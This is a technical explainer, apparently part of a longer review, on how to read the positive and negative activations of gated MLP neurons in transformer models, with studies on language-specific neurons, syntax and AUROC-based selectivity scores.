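The gate input and the linear branch can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases. The table shows them for a SwiGLU neuron with a gate input of 3 or −3 and a linear branch of 4 or −4.

| Gate input g | Linear branch u | Gate value SiLU(g) | Product value h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.86 | 11.43 | large positive |
| 3 | −4 | 2.86 | −11.43 | large negative |
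| −3 | 4 | −0.14 | −0.57 | small negative |
| −3 | −4 | −0.14 | 0.57 | small positive |

When the gate is positive, the product has the same sign as the linear branch, as in the original GLU. A negative gate flips the sign and makes the product much smaller in magnitude. For the same linear-branch value, a positive gate input x gives a product exactly eˣ times as large in magnitude as a gate input of −x, which is about 20 times as large when x is 3.

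When the gate is negative, the product can still reach 0.278 times the size of the linear branch, so a linear branch of −20 can produce an activation of up to 5.6. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) report neurons for which it is clearly wrong to treat SiLU and GELU as essentially ReLU, which they note people often do.

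In a ReGLU neuron, a negative gate input always gives zero, but the large negative product in the second row remains. Strongly negative activations therefore do not depend on SiLU's dip below zero. They occur with a sigmoid, ReLU, GELU or SiLU gate whenever the gate is open and the linear branch is negative.

This matters for ESM-3 and ESM-C, the two protein models that Pomerants and colleagues studied. ESM-C uses SwiGLU, according to EvolutionaryScale's announcement, *ESM Cambrian*, and Biohub's model card for the size in the study, *ESMC 600M*. Pomerants and colleagues give one gated formula for both models and write the nonlinearity only as σ, so the formula doesn't specify which nonlinearity ESM-3 uses. With any of the usual choices, ESM-3's neurons can also have large negative activations.

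### The same neuron with the opposite sign

Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of both w₂ and the output vector leaves the neuron's contribution to the residual stream unchanged on every token. Reversing w₂ changes the sign of the linear branch and therefore of the activation, but reversing the output vector cancels that change.

The reversal changes the neuron's AUROC from A to 1 − A. A neuron that scores 0.95 for plural nouns would score 0.05 after the reversal, even though the model's output is identical for every text. A plain AUROC can therefore give very different scores to two neurons that do the same thing. If the initial weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, training is equally likely to produce either version.

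Unlike a gated neuron, a ReLU neuron has no equivalent with activations of the opposite sign. Reversing its input vector makes it respond to different tokens, and reversing its output vector changes what it adds to the layer's output. In a ReLU model, an AUROC near 0 means that the neuron is off or nearly off when the concept is present. In a gated model, it can also mean that the neuron responds to the concept with large negative activations.

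### Three places to read an activation

Researchers use the word "activation" for at least three numbers in a gated MLP: the gate input g, the gate value SiLU(g) and the product value h. They can also record the linear branch u. Vankadaru and colleagues recorded gate values. Pomerants and colleagues use the product value and call it the "post-activation", a term that could easily suggest the gate value because only the gate branch passes through the activation function.

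Zhou (2026) also uses the product value in *FearCaut-Qwen*, a study that looked for neurons in a vision-language model that respond to emotional images. The study recorded the vector that enters the down projection, another name for the output projection. This avoids the ambiguity because the projection multiplies exactly these values by the output vectors.

The choice can change an AUROC completely. The table shows one SwiGLU neuron on two concept tokens and two others.

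| Token | Gate input | Gate value | Linear branch | Product value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| concept | 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 |
| concept | −1.2 | −0.28 | 2 | −0.56 |
| other | −3 | −0.14 | 1 | −0.14 |
| other | −5 | −0.03 | 1 | −0.03 |
| **AUROC** | **1** | **0.5** | | **0** |

Both concept tokens have higher gate inputs than the other tokens, so the AUROC of the gate inputs is 1. The AUROC of the gate values is 0.5 because SiLU does not preserve order. The concept token at −1.2 is near SiLU's minimum, so its gate value is lower than those of the tokens at −3 and −5, where SiLU is closer to zero.

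The AUROC then drops from 0.5 to 0 because the linear branch differs from token to token. It is negative on the concept token with the highest gate value, which moves that token from the top of the ranking to the bottom. If the linear branch were the same positive number on all four tokens, the gate values and the products would have the same AUROC.

Multiplying by the linear branch can also improve the separation. Suppose a concept token has a gate input of 3 and a linear branch of 3, while two other tokens have (3, 0) and (−3, 3). The concept token's gate value equals that of the first token and exceeds that of the second, so the gate alone has an AUROC of 0.75. The linear branch alone also has an AUROC of 0.75. The product is 8.57 on the concept token and 0 and −0.43 on the others, for an AUROC of 1. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons that may work this way, which they call "double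 checking". Each neuron's two input vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept.

A score based on gate values can show that the gate branch carries information about a concept. A researcher needs the product value to measure how well the neuron's contribution to the residual stream tracks the concept.

### How often the values are positive

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) measured the signs of gate values and product values in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. It used 50,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages and averaged over all neurons in each layer.

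| | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive gate values, average | 24.7% | 28.9% |
| Positive gate values, range across layers | 16.3% to 47.9% | 18.4% to 45.6% |
| Positive product values, average | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Positive product values, range across layers | 49.9% to 50.1% | 49.9% to 50.2% |

Gate values are negative about three quarters of the time. SiLU preserves the sign of its input, so the gate inputs are negative just as often, and this imbalance must come from the learned weights. Product values are positive almost exactly half of the time in every layer.

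The sign symmetry probably explains why the average is close to 50%. Each neuron could equally well have had the opposite sign, so mostly positive neurons should be about as common as mostly negative ones, and their deviations from 50% cancel in the average. An individual neuron can still be far from 50%. Even if the rates of individual neurons had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer would usually be within a few tenths of a point of 50%.

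A positive product is also poor evidence that the gate is positive. Suppose the gate is positive on 25% of tokens and the linear branch is positive on half of tokens, regardless of the gate's sign. Both are then positive on 12.5% of tokens and both are negative on 37.5%. Three quarters of positive products would therefore come from a negative gate, which tends to give small activations. Counting a neuron as active whenever its product is positive would mix these cases with those where the gate is positive.

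A test with language-specific neurons suggests that this problem is serious in practice. The existing method LAPE selects such neurons by how often their values are positive in each language. The researchers replaced each selected neuron's gate value with its average on other languages, then divided the harm to predictions in the target language by the harm in the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio was 22.8 when LAPE used gate values to select neurons but only 4.5 when it used product values. For the researchers' own method, which compares the full distributions of values, including the negative ones, the ratio fell by a much smaller proportion, from 273.7 to 193.9.

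### A neuron whose sign is not enough

A gated neuron can behave differently in each of the four sign combinations. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that separates them. They ran OLMo-7B, an open SwiGLU model, on about 20 million tokens of text and recorded how often each combination occurred for every neuron and which texts gave the strongest values within it.

One of their examples is neuron 31.9634, in the last of the model's 32 layers. Its output vector closely matches the direction that makes the model predict the word "again", and both of its input vectors point roughly the opposite way. Because the two input vectors are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate input and the linear branch to usually have the same sign, which would make most activations positive.

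The data contradicted this. On 67.7% of tokens, the gate was positive and the linear branch negative, so the activation was negative. The strongest of these activations, which reached −5.12, usually occurred when the next word was an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". When both values were positive, the activation reached 3.48, but there was no obvious pattern. The strongest example was on "door" before "often", and the next was on the end of "volcanoes" before "body". There was also no clear pattern when the gate was negative and the linear branch positive.

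The neuron behaves as its weights suggest when the gate and linear values are both negative, which happens on 17.34% of tokens. The strongest activations in this group occur where "again" is the next word or a plausible one, for instance on "once", as in "once again". The input vectors make both values negative when the residual stream already points toward "again", so their product is positive and the neuron adds more of "again". These activations never exceed 1.58, because the gate value cannot go below −0.278. Reaching 1.58 requires a linear value of about −5.7 or lower.

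A list of the neuron's highest and lowest activations would not show this behavior, because activations with a positive gate fill both ends. AUROC could still detect it. If every token before "again" belonged to the group with two negative values, each would have a positive activation and rank above at least the 67.7% of tokens in the largest group. The AUROC for "the next word is 'again'" would then be at least about 0.68, even if no such token came near the top of the list.

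A good AUROC does not show how a neuron produces its response. A positive activation of 1.5 could be the product of two negative values, where the likely next word is "again", or of two positive ones, where Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern. The signed score does not distinguish these cases either, because it uses only the sign of the product. A researcher has to record the sign of the gate as well as the product, and score tokens with positive and negative gates separately.

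## What negative activations do in language models

A negative activation can be a response to something in the text, or it can be the value a neuron has when nothing relevant is there. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the negative values and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. What a negative value means also depends heavily on where they measure it. A strongly negative product value means the neuron is active, but a negative gate value is always close to zero and often means that the gate is nearly closed.

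### Two input directions in one neuron

Gerstner and Schütze describe an idealized neuron whose negative product values are as informative as its positive ones. Its gate and output vectors both point in the direction that predicts the word "review", while its linear input vector detects contexts that call for a verb. The gate opens when "review" is already a likely next word. If the context calls for a verb, the linear branch is positive and the neuron makes "review" more likely. Otherwise, the linear branch is negative and the neuron makes "review" less likely.

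The two signs also respond to different inputs. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the product value is roughly

h ≈ g × u = [(u + g)² − (u − g)²] ÷ 4

With a gate input g of 3, a linear branch u of 4 gives (49 − 1)/4 = 12, and a linear branch of −4 gives (1 − 49)/4 = −12. The exact values are 11.43 and −11.43. A large positive activation therefore needs a large u + g, while a large negative one needs u − g to be far below zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) concludes that each neuron has one effective input direction per sign, w₂ + w₁ for positive and w₂ − w₁ for negative. The two are perpendicular if w₁ and w₂ have the same length, and the paper describes them as approximately perpendicular in practice. A neuron can therefore activate negatively for something unrelated to what makes it activate positively.

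A comparison with transcoders suggests that language models use both positive and negative activations. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate an MLP using a larger set of rarely active features. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 93% of neurons had at least one closely matching feature in a transcoder with about 256,000 features. In another transcoder of about that size, the typical matched neuron had two such features, one for each sign. Transcoder features normally can't be negative, so imitating a neuron's negative activations takes a second feature. Training would be unlikely to produce that feature if negative activations contributed nothing.

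### Counting only positive values

Research on language-specific neurons allows a direct comparison between a method that ignores negative values and one that uses them. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that ignores them, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which counts a neuron as active on a token only if its gate value is above zero.

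For each neuron, LAPE computes the share of tokens in each language on which the neuron is active. Dividing these rates by their sum gives shares q₁, q₂ and so on, one per language, and the score is their entropy:

LAPE = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

A low score means the neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages. Tang and colleagues kept the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores, provided they were active often enough in at least one language. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the threshold was more than 51.5% of tokens.

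Two neurons can separate French from other languages equally well but get very different LAPE scores if their signs are opposite. Suppose one neuron has a positive gate value on 95% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of six other languages. Its score is 0.98, well below the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages. A second neuron has the signs reversed, with positive values on 5% of French tokens and 95% of tokens in each of the others. Its score is 1.83, because its positive values are spread almost evenly over the other six languages.

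In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, LAPE found 836 neurons for English and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages. Tang and colleagues speculated that English needs fewer neurons because it dominates the training data. Another possibility is that LAPE missed English neurons because their gate values on English are not positive.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tests this possibility with a method called DLN. It also reads gate values, but it compares their whole distributions. For two languages with densities p and q, the overlap coefficient is

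overlap = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

This is the area that the two curves share, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. DLN computes it for every pair of languages and splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. The smaller group becomes the neuron's language set. DLN keeps the neuron if this largest overlap is no more than a threshold, which was 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B. If both distributions were normal with the same spread, an overlap of 0.40 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.88, or 0.12 if the language from the neuron's set had the lower values.

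The researchers found four patterns among neurons that DLN assigned to a single language. LAPE can detect only the first.

| Gate values on the neuron's language | Gate values on other languages | Why LAPE finds or misses the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | finds it, since activity is concentrated in one language |
| negative | positive | misses it, since activity is spread over the other languages |
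| positive | positive, but of a different size | misses it, since all the rates are high |
| negative | negative, but of a different size | misses it, since no rate is high enough |

In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the gate values of one language's neurons with their averages on the other languages raised the loss on that language by 1.20 on average and on the others by 0.006. The contrast with LAPE was largest for English. Replacing the gate values of DLN's 188 English neurons raised the loss on English by 1.47 and lowered accuracy in English by 6.6 points on a reading test and 12 points on grade-school math. Doing the same with LAPE's 61 English neurons raised the loss by 0.004 and lowered accuracy by less than half a point on each test.

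DLN did worse than LAPE on Chinese. It assigned only 27 neurons to Chinese alone, and replacing their values had almost no effect. About 93% of the Chinese neurons it found were also assigned to another language, usually Japanese. Replacing the values of the 232 neurons assigned to both Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

The DLN results also support part of Tang and colleagues' explanation. English accounted for 6% of the single-language neurons DLN identified in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1% for LAPE, but French, Spanish and Indonesian still had at least three times as many as English.

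### English neurons and nearly closed gates

Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons had a negative average gate value on English, depending on the model. For the other languages, the share was at most 9%. To test what these negative-region neurons do when a model writes text, the researchers tried to switch the output language. They set neurons for the original language to their average on other languages, and neurons for the new language to their average on that language. The table shows how often a language classifier recognized the output as the intended language, averaged over six languages.

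| Switch | English neurons with a negative mean | English neurons with a positive mean | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| from English to another language | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| from another language to English | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Only the negative group worked reliably for leaving English. Its 68 top-ranked neurons, as many as in the whole positive group, reached 0.76, so its larger size does not explain the result. The positive group sometimes worked for Chinese (0.39) and Japanese (0.49) but never for the other four languages.

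The researchers conclude that the negative-region neurons form a distinct circuit for switching away from English, with information encoded in their negative values. However, another of their experiments suggests that the negative values do very little. Setting the gate values of Llama's 188 English neurons to zero raised the loss on English by only 0.011. Their average gate value was +0.05 on English and +0.69 on the other languages, so most of these gates are already nearly closed on English text and setting them to zero changes little. Replacing the values with the non-English average, which opens the gates, raised the loss by 1.466.

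The simplest explanation is that most of these neurons respond to languages other than English and barely activate on English. Opening their gates during English text would then falsely signal that the text is in another language, which would also explain why they switch the output away from English so effectively. Their low AUROC for "this token is English" would reflect their selectivity for other languages, but their negative gate values on English would not themselves be the response.

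### Other sites and a control for size

LAPE has the same trouble with product values in a second model, and so does another method that counts positive values. The table shows selectivity on Wikipedia text, measured here as the rise in loss on a neuron's own language divided by the rise on the others. The middle method is a variant of LAPE from *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs’ Multilingual Capabilities?* (2026) that also favors neurons whose values are often positive in at least one language.

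| Model | Values used to select | Values replaced | LAPE | LAPE variant | DLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | gate | gate | 22.8 | 126.0 | 273.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | product | gate | 4.5 | 13.3 | 193.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | product | product | 3.9 | 9.9 | 97.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | gate | gate | 28.2 | 89.5 | 296.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | product | gate | 7.4 | 8.8 | 187.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | product | product | 5.3 | 9.2 | 57.4 |

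Product values are positive about half the time in every language, so counting positive values does little to distinguish between languages. DLN loses less selectivity because the distributions can still differ in shape and position. Its selectivity falls further when the researchers also switch from replacing gate values to replacing product values. They attribute this to the replacement making smaller changes, since a neuron's average product value varies about four times less between languages than its average gate value.

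The product-value results are not broken down by sign. Because reversing a gated neuron's sign leaves its function unchanged, about half of the neurons selected by product value should have lower values on their own language than on the others. Some of those lower values could be large negative responses, unlike the English gate values.

Large changes to activations might do damage whichever neurons are changed, so the researchers also ran a control. They shifted random neurons from the same layers by as many standard deviations as the DLN neurons, between 1.6 and 2.2. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the loss by 0.013 on both the target language and the others, while changing the DLN neurons raised it by 1.198 on the target language. The damage therefore depends on which neurons are changed. The control does not settle whether the DLN neurons' negative values are responses, because opening a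 closed "not English" gate would also do more damage than shifting random neurons.

The study covers seven languages and only gated models that use SiLU. The main result for English also holds in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where the DLN neurons raised the loss on English by 1.49 and LAPE's neurons raised it by 0.23.

### Negative gate inputs and grammar

A nearly closed gate can still matter. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied the input to the nonlinearity, which in a gated model is the gate input. They focused on "Wasserstein neurons", whose input distributions are far from normal. To find them, they rescaled each neuron's inputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution, which is the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into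 the other. Neurons with a high distance also tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs.

Kong and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the highest distance in each layer and set their gate inputs to zero whenever they were negative. Positive gate inputs stayed as they were. They compared this with two controls:

- The same change to a random 1% of neurons.
- The same change to enough of the neurons with the lowest distances to cause an equal rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This took 40% of neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

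The table shows accuracy on Targeted Syntactic Evaluation, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one that differs only slightly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Unchanged | Wasserstein neurons | Matched for perplexity | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
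| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

On BLiMP, a broader grammar test, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points with the Wasserstein neurons and by about 1 point at most with the controls. Eight tests of science, reading and common sense showed the opposite pattern in Llama, where the average score fell by about 4 points with the Wasserstein neurons and 11 with the perplexity-matched control. This pattern was much weaker in Qwen, where scores fell further with the Wasserstein neurons than with the matched control on four of the eight tests.

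The damage to grammar started early in the network. In Llama, changing only the first four layers raised the error rate by 20 percentage points on sentences with words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negation nearby.

Negative inputs to a neuron's nonlinearity can carry information, as in one neuron in Pythia 1.4B, an older model without gates. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens that were similar as inputs but that the neuron separated widely, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both inputs to the nonlinearity were negative, but one was much further below zero. GELU maps the more negative input closer to zero than the other, so the neuron's outputs still differ.

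These experiments concern the sign of the gate rather than that of the product. Setting negative gate inputs to zero removes small products of both signs but keeps the large negative products from open gates. The results therefore show that grammar depends on what passes through nearly closed gates in a few neurons, regardless of the product's sign.

### Reversing the negative outputs

Kong and colleagues also changed negative gate values to positive ones of the same size, so that −0.2 became +0.2. Doing this to the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2277, which means the model could barely predict text. Setting the negative inputs of the top 2% to zero only about doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral. Setting their positive inputs to zero did more damage, but less than reversing the signs. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign of these values carries essential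 information.

Reversing the sign of a negative value also changes it twice as much as setting it to zero. For example, moving −0.2 to +0.2 is a shift of 0.4, while moving it to zero is a shift of 0.2. The reversal also changes the neuron's average output, because gate values are negative on most tokens. A model can depend on that average even if the neuron's output is nearly the same on every token and carries no information about the text. Researchers could test whether the differences between negative values matter apart from the average by replacing each negative value with the neuron's average negative value. This would keep the average output but remove those differences.

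### Neurons that change sign with correct reasoning

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan et al., 2026) used the sign of a neuron's activation to choose which neurons to adjust. The paper describes these activations as the output of SwiGLU, which is the product value, but its formula for the adjustment includes only one of the two input projections.

They first had a model solve the same problems several times and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. For each neuron, they averaged the activation over every token of each solution and then over solutions. They kept a neuron only if one average was positive and the other negative:

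(mean on correct solutions) × (mean on incorrect solutions) < 0

A neuron with a mean activation of +0.3 during correct reasoning and −0.2 during incorrect reasoning would pass, because on average it adds its output vector in the first case and subtracts it in the second. A neuron with means of 2.0 and 1.0 would not pass, even though the difference between its means is twice as large, because on average it adds its output vector in both cases.

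Dong and colleagues took the 50 neurons with the largest differences among those that passed and moved their activations toward the values typical of correct solutions. They changed the activations only when a separate classifier predicted that the model would fail. The table shows how many problems Qwen3-1.7B solved from two years of AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, with the full method and with parts of it removed.

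| Version | AIME 2024 (23 problems) | AIME 2025 (22 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11 (47.8%) | 9 (40.9%) |
| Full method | 14 (60.9%) | 12 (54.5%) |
| Without the sign rule | 12 (52.2%) | 10 (45.5%) |
| Neurons chosen by a classifier's weights instead of mean differences | 10 (43.5%) | 11 (50.0%) |
| Without predicting failures | 13 (56.5%) | 10 (45.5%) |
| Random neurons | 8 (34.8%) | 6 (27.3%) |

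The sign rule accounts for two extra problems in each year. In a separate comparison, the model solved 13 of the 2024 problems when the 50 neurons were chosen by the size of the difference alone, which reduces the rule's gain for that year to one. On a larger set of 150 AIME problems, the model solved 71 without adjustment, 76 with neurons chosen by size alone and 79 with the sign rule. Even if the rule gained three problems over size alone and lost none, chance would produce a result this one-sided a quarter of the time.

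These results are weak evidence that a change of sign is more useful than an equally large change that keeps the sign. They also aren't evidence about individual tokens, because a solution can run to thousands of tokens, and a slightly negative average can result from many strongly positive and strongly negative activations.

### How many negative activations have a clear meaning

None of these studies shows that most negative activations correspond to a concept a person could name. DLN selected 3,626 (0.8%) of Llama-3.1-8B's nearly 460,000 neurons, and most of those had positive averages on their own language. Kong and colleagues needed only 1% of neurons to damage grammar, and Dong and colleagues adjusted 50 neurons. All three chose neurons because they stood out, so their findings may not apply to typical neurons. A neuron's effect on the model's output also does not show what the neuron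 detects.

Shabalin and Piotrowski come closer to testing typical activations. They treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate features and measured how well one feature's text examples could be distinguished from those of other features. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples included only the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores when the examples covered the whole range. A neuron's strongly negative activations may therefore have a clear meaning, while its many weaker negative activations mix several meanings.

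A neuron with a high AUROC does not necessarily have a clear meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that could detect 1,500 specific two-word phrases, and the neurons they found had an average AUROC of 0.988. But at each neuron's strongest activation, the neuron was responding to the target phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features.

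## The signed AUROC score and its alternatives

A gated neuron that responds to a concept with strongly negative activations has a plain AUROC near 0, even if it separates the concept tokens perfectly. Pomerants and colleagues correct for this with a signed score, which replaces the AUROC with 1 − AUROC when most of the neuron's activations on the concept are negative. Other researchers count an AUROC far from 0.5 in either direction as evidence of selectivity, or treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate detectors. These methods can give completely different results for the same neuron.

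### How the signed score works

The signed score S for one neuron and one concept takes four steps:

1. Split the tokens into the concept group and the rest, and record the neuron's product value on each token.
2. Compute the plain AUROC, A.
3. Count the positive and the negative activations on the concept tokens.
4. If most of them are positive, set S = A. If most are negative, set S = 1 − A.

Pomerants and colleagues repeat this for every concept and assign the neuron to the concept with the highest score. They call the result simply the AUROC. A value of 0.95 in their paper can therefore mean that the concept tokens have either positive, unusually high activations or negative, unusually low ones.

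The ten-token example from earlier has positive activations on all four concept tokens, so S equals A, which is 0.958. Multiplying every activation by −1 lowers A to 0.042 and makes the four concept activations negative, so S is 1 − 0.042 = 0.958. S stays the same for any neuron without a tie in step 3, because reversing the signs swaps A with 1 − A and also reverses the majority sign, and the two changes cancel. Training could have produced either version of a gated neuron, and both versions have the same S.

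### The case for measuring from zero

The argument for the signed score rests on the neuron's contribution to the residual stream, which is its activation times a fixed output vector. This contribution is zero when the activation is zero and grows as the activation moves away from zero in either direction, so it is reasonable to treat a move away from zero as the neuron's response. If the neuron detects a concept, the concept tokens should lie at one end of its range, at the top if it responds with positive activations and at the bottom if it responds with negative ones.

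Pomerants and colleagues connect this to the common practice of judging a neuron by the tokens that activate it most strongly. A gated neuron has two sets of such tokens, one at the top of its activation range and one at the bottom, and the signed score is meant to capture selectivity for a concept at either end.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong activations in gated MLPs fall into two groups of roughly equal size, one positive and one negative. The gate is open in both, but the linear branch is strongly positive in the first and strongly negative in the second. Looking only at the highest activations would therefore miss about half of the strong ones.

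The weakest step in the argument is equating a response with distance from zero. A neuron contributes nothing when its activation is zero, but the rest of the model may be adapted to a different typical activation. Whether this matters depends on how the neuron's activations on the concept compare with its other activations.

### Four combinations of sign and direction

A neuron's activations on concept tokens can be mostly positive or mostly negative, and higher or lower than its activations on other tokens. The table gives an example of each combination, using four concept tokens and six others. The two-sided score is the larger of A and 1 − A. The last column is the AUROC after replacing each activation with its absolute value.

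| Concept activations are | Concept tokens | Other tokens | A | S | Two-sided | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive and higher | 2.1, 1.7, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.1, 0, −0.2, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.917 |
| negative and lower | −2.1, −1.7, −0.9, −0.4 | −0.5, −0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.042 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.917 |
| positive and lower | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.35, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.958 | 0.042 |
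| negative and higher | −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 | −0.35, −0.8, −0.9, −1.1, −1.2, −1.5 | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.958 | 0.042 |

When a neuron's activations on the concept are positive but lower than on other tokens, only the two-sided score is high. The neuron is nearly inactive on the concept and active on everything else. A low activation reliably indicates the concept, so the neuron carries information about it, but it would be more natural to call the neuron a detector of the other tokens.

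When the concept activations are negative but higher than the others, the signed score misses a neuron that plain AUROC finds. This neuron is the previous one with all its signs reversed, so it is also nearly silent on the concept. Plain AUROC gives these two equivalent neurons opposite scores, as it does with the first two neurons in the table. Each of the other three scores is the same for both neurons in a pair, which is a good reason to prefer any of them to plain AUROC for product values.

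Plain AUROC is easier to defend for gate inputs because a high gate input always means an open gate, so reversing its sign changes what the neuron does. Harada and Hamada used a similar one-sided ranking, sorting sentences from highest to lowest pre-activation (the value before the nonlinearity) and computing average precision from that order. A unit with consistently low values on a personality trait would score poorly.

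The absolute-value score compares the sizes of the neuron's contributions, because the output vector has the same length on every token. It equals S when all the activations have the same sign. If they are all positive, taking absolute values changes nothing and both scores are A. If they are all negative, taking absolute values reverses their order and both scores are 1 − A. The two scores can differ when the other tokens have both positive and negative activations. In the top row of the table, the concept token at 0.4 has a higher activation than the token at −0.6 but a smaller absolute value, which lowers the absolute-value score to 0.917.

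### When a neuron's usual activation is not zero

Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 3 on almost all text and about 1 on plural nouns. It adds three times its output vector nearly everywhere, and later layers can learn to treat that as a constant. Plural nouns then stand out because the activation drops by 2, even though the drop brings it closer to zero. The signed score would be near 0, because activations are lower on plural nouns than on other text.

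Some neurons are active on nearly every input. Arora and colleagues traced which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributed to its answers on several tasks. They found 12 neurons that appeared in every data set and at many token positions, and removed them by hand because they seemed to carry no information about the task.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes measuring each neuron against its own usual behavior. The paper points out that one neuron may have a typical activation near 0 and another near 3, and that some vary by tenths and others by tens. It converts each activation x to

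z = (x − μ₀) ÷ σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary text. A z of −2 means that the activation is two standard deviations below normal, whatever its original sign.

Wilam applied this to the product values of OpenCoder-1.5B, a SwiGLU model trained on code. To measure the response to a Python "for" loop, the method averages z at the word "for" when it begins a loop and subtracts the average when "for" appears elsewhere, such as in a comment or a variable name. The usual activation cancels in the subtraction, so only the standard deviation affects the result.

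Wilam set the top 5% of neurons for each of 16 constructs to zero. For 14 of the constructs, this raised the model's loss at the end of pretraining by more than zeroing the same number of random neurons did, with a median difference of 0.40 nats (a unit of prediction error). This shows that neurons chosen this way affect predictions, but since the comparison was with random sets, it doesn't show that they matter more than neurons chosen by distance from zero.

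The definition of "usual" also affects which neurons rank highest. Wilam computed separate means and standard deviations for 20 kinds of position, based on the type of token and how far into the prompt it came. With coarser divisions, the median overlap with the original top 5% of neurons was only 0.73 to 0.87. Depending on the division, the top neurons for 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs changed more than they did when Wilam generated new prompts.

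A single fixed baseline is easy to add to AUROC. Subtracting a constant from all of a neuron's activations leaves A unchanged, so it can affect S only by changing how many activations are positive or negative. In the "positive and lower" example, the median activation on the other tokens is 1.0. Subtracting it makes all the activations on the concept tokens negative (−0.9, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6), so S rises from 0.042 to 0.958.

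However, this correction nearly turns the signed score into the two-sided score. Leaving ties aside, a concept token below the median of the other tokens has a higher activation than at most half of them. If half of the concept tokens were below the median, A could therefore be at most

½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75

If A is above 0.75, most concept tokens are above the median, so the corrected S equals A. Likewise, if A is below 0.25, the corrected S equals 1 − A. The corrected score and the two-sided score therefore agree on every neuron that separates the groups well. Only the signed score relies on the assumption that zero is the right baseline.

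That assumption is reasonable for studying the neuron's own contribution to the residual stream, but harder to justify for studying the information it provides to later layers, because they can use a drop in activation from 3 to 1 as easily as a rise from 0 to 2.

### Accepting either direction

The two-sided score equals 0.5 + |A − 0.5|, so ranking neurons by it orders them by how far their AUROC is from 0.5. Arora and colleagues used this ranking to find neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add two numbers below 100. They split 10,000 addition problems by the last digit of the sum and computed an AUROC for each neuron and digit. For every digit, they found at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

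They ranked the problems by attribution scores instead of activations. An attribution score estimates how much a neuron raised or lowered the model's output scores for the most likely next tokens. It multiplies the activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation. Reversing the neuron's sign flips the sign of both factors, so the attribution stays the same. Its sign therefore indicates whether the neuron raised or lowered those output scores, while the sign of the activation is arbitrary.

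One neuron from this experiment, number 9428 in the last layer, shows how a high AUROC can reflect the absence of a response. For its negative activations, Arora and colleagues report these values:

| Last digit of the sum | AUROC | Average attribution on these sums | Average attribution on other sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.00% | −0.61% |
| 6 | 0.199 | −1.17% | −0.48% |

The neuron's negative side contributes nothing on sums ending in 5, and the AUROC for 5 is high only because that side lowers the output scores on other sums. On sums ending in 6, it lowers the output scores more than usual. The two-sided score is 0.939 for 5 and 0.801 for 6, so the digit on which the negative side has no effect ranks above the one on which it has the largest effect. A researcher can catch this by looking at the averages next to the score.

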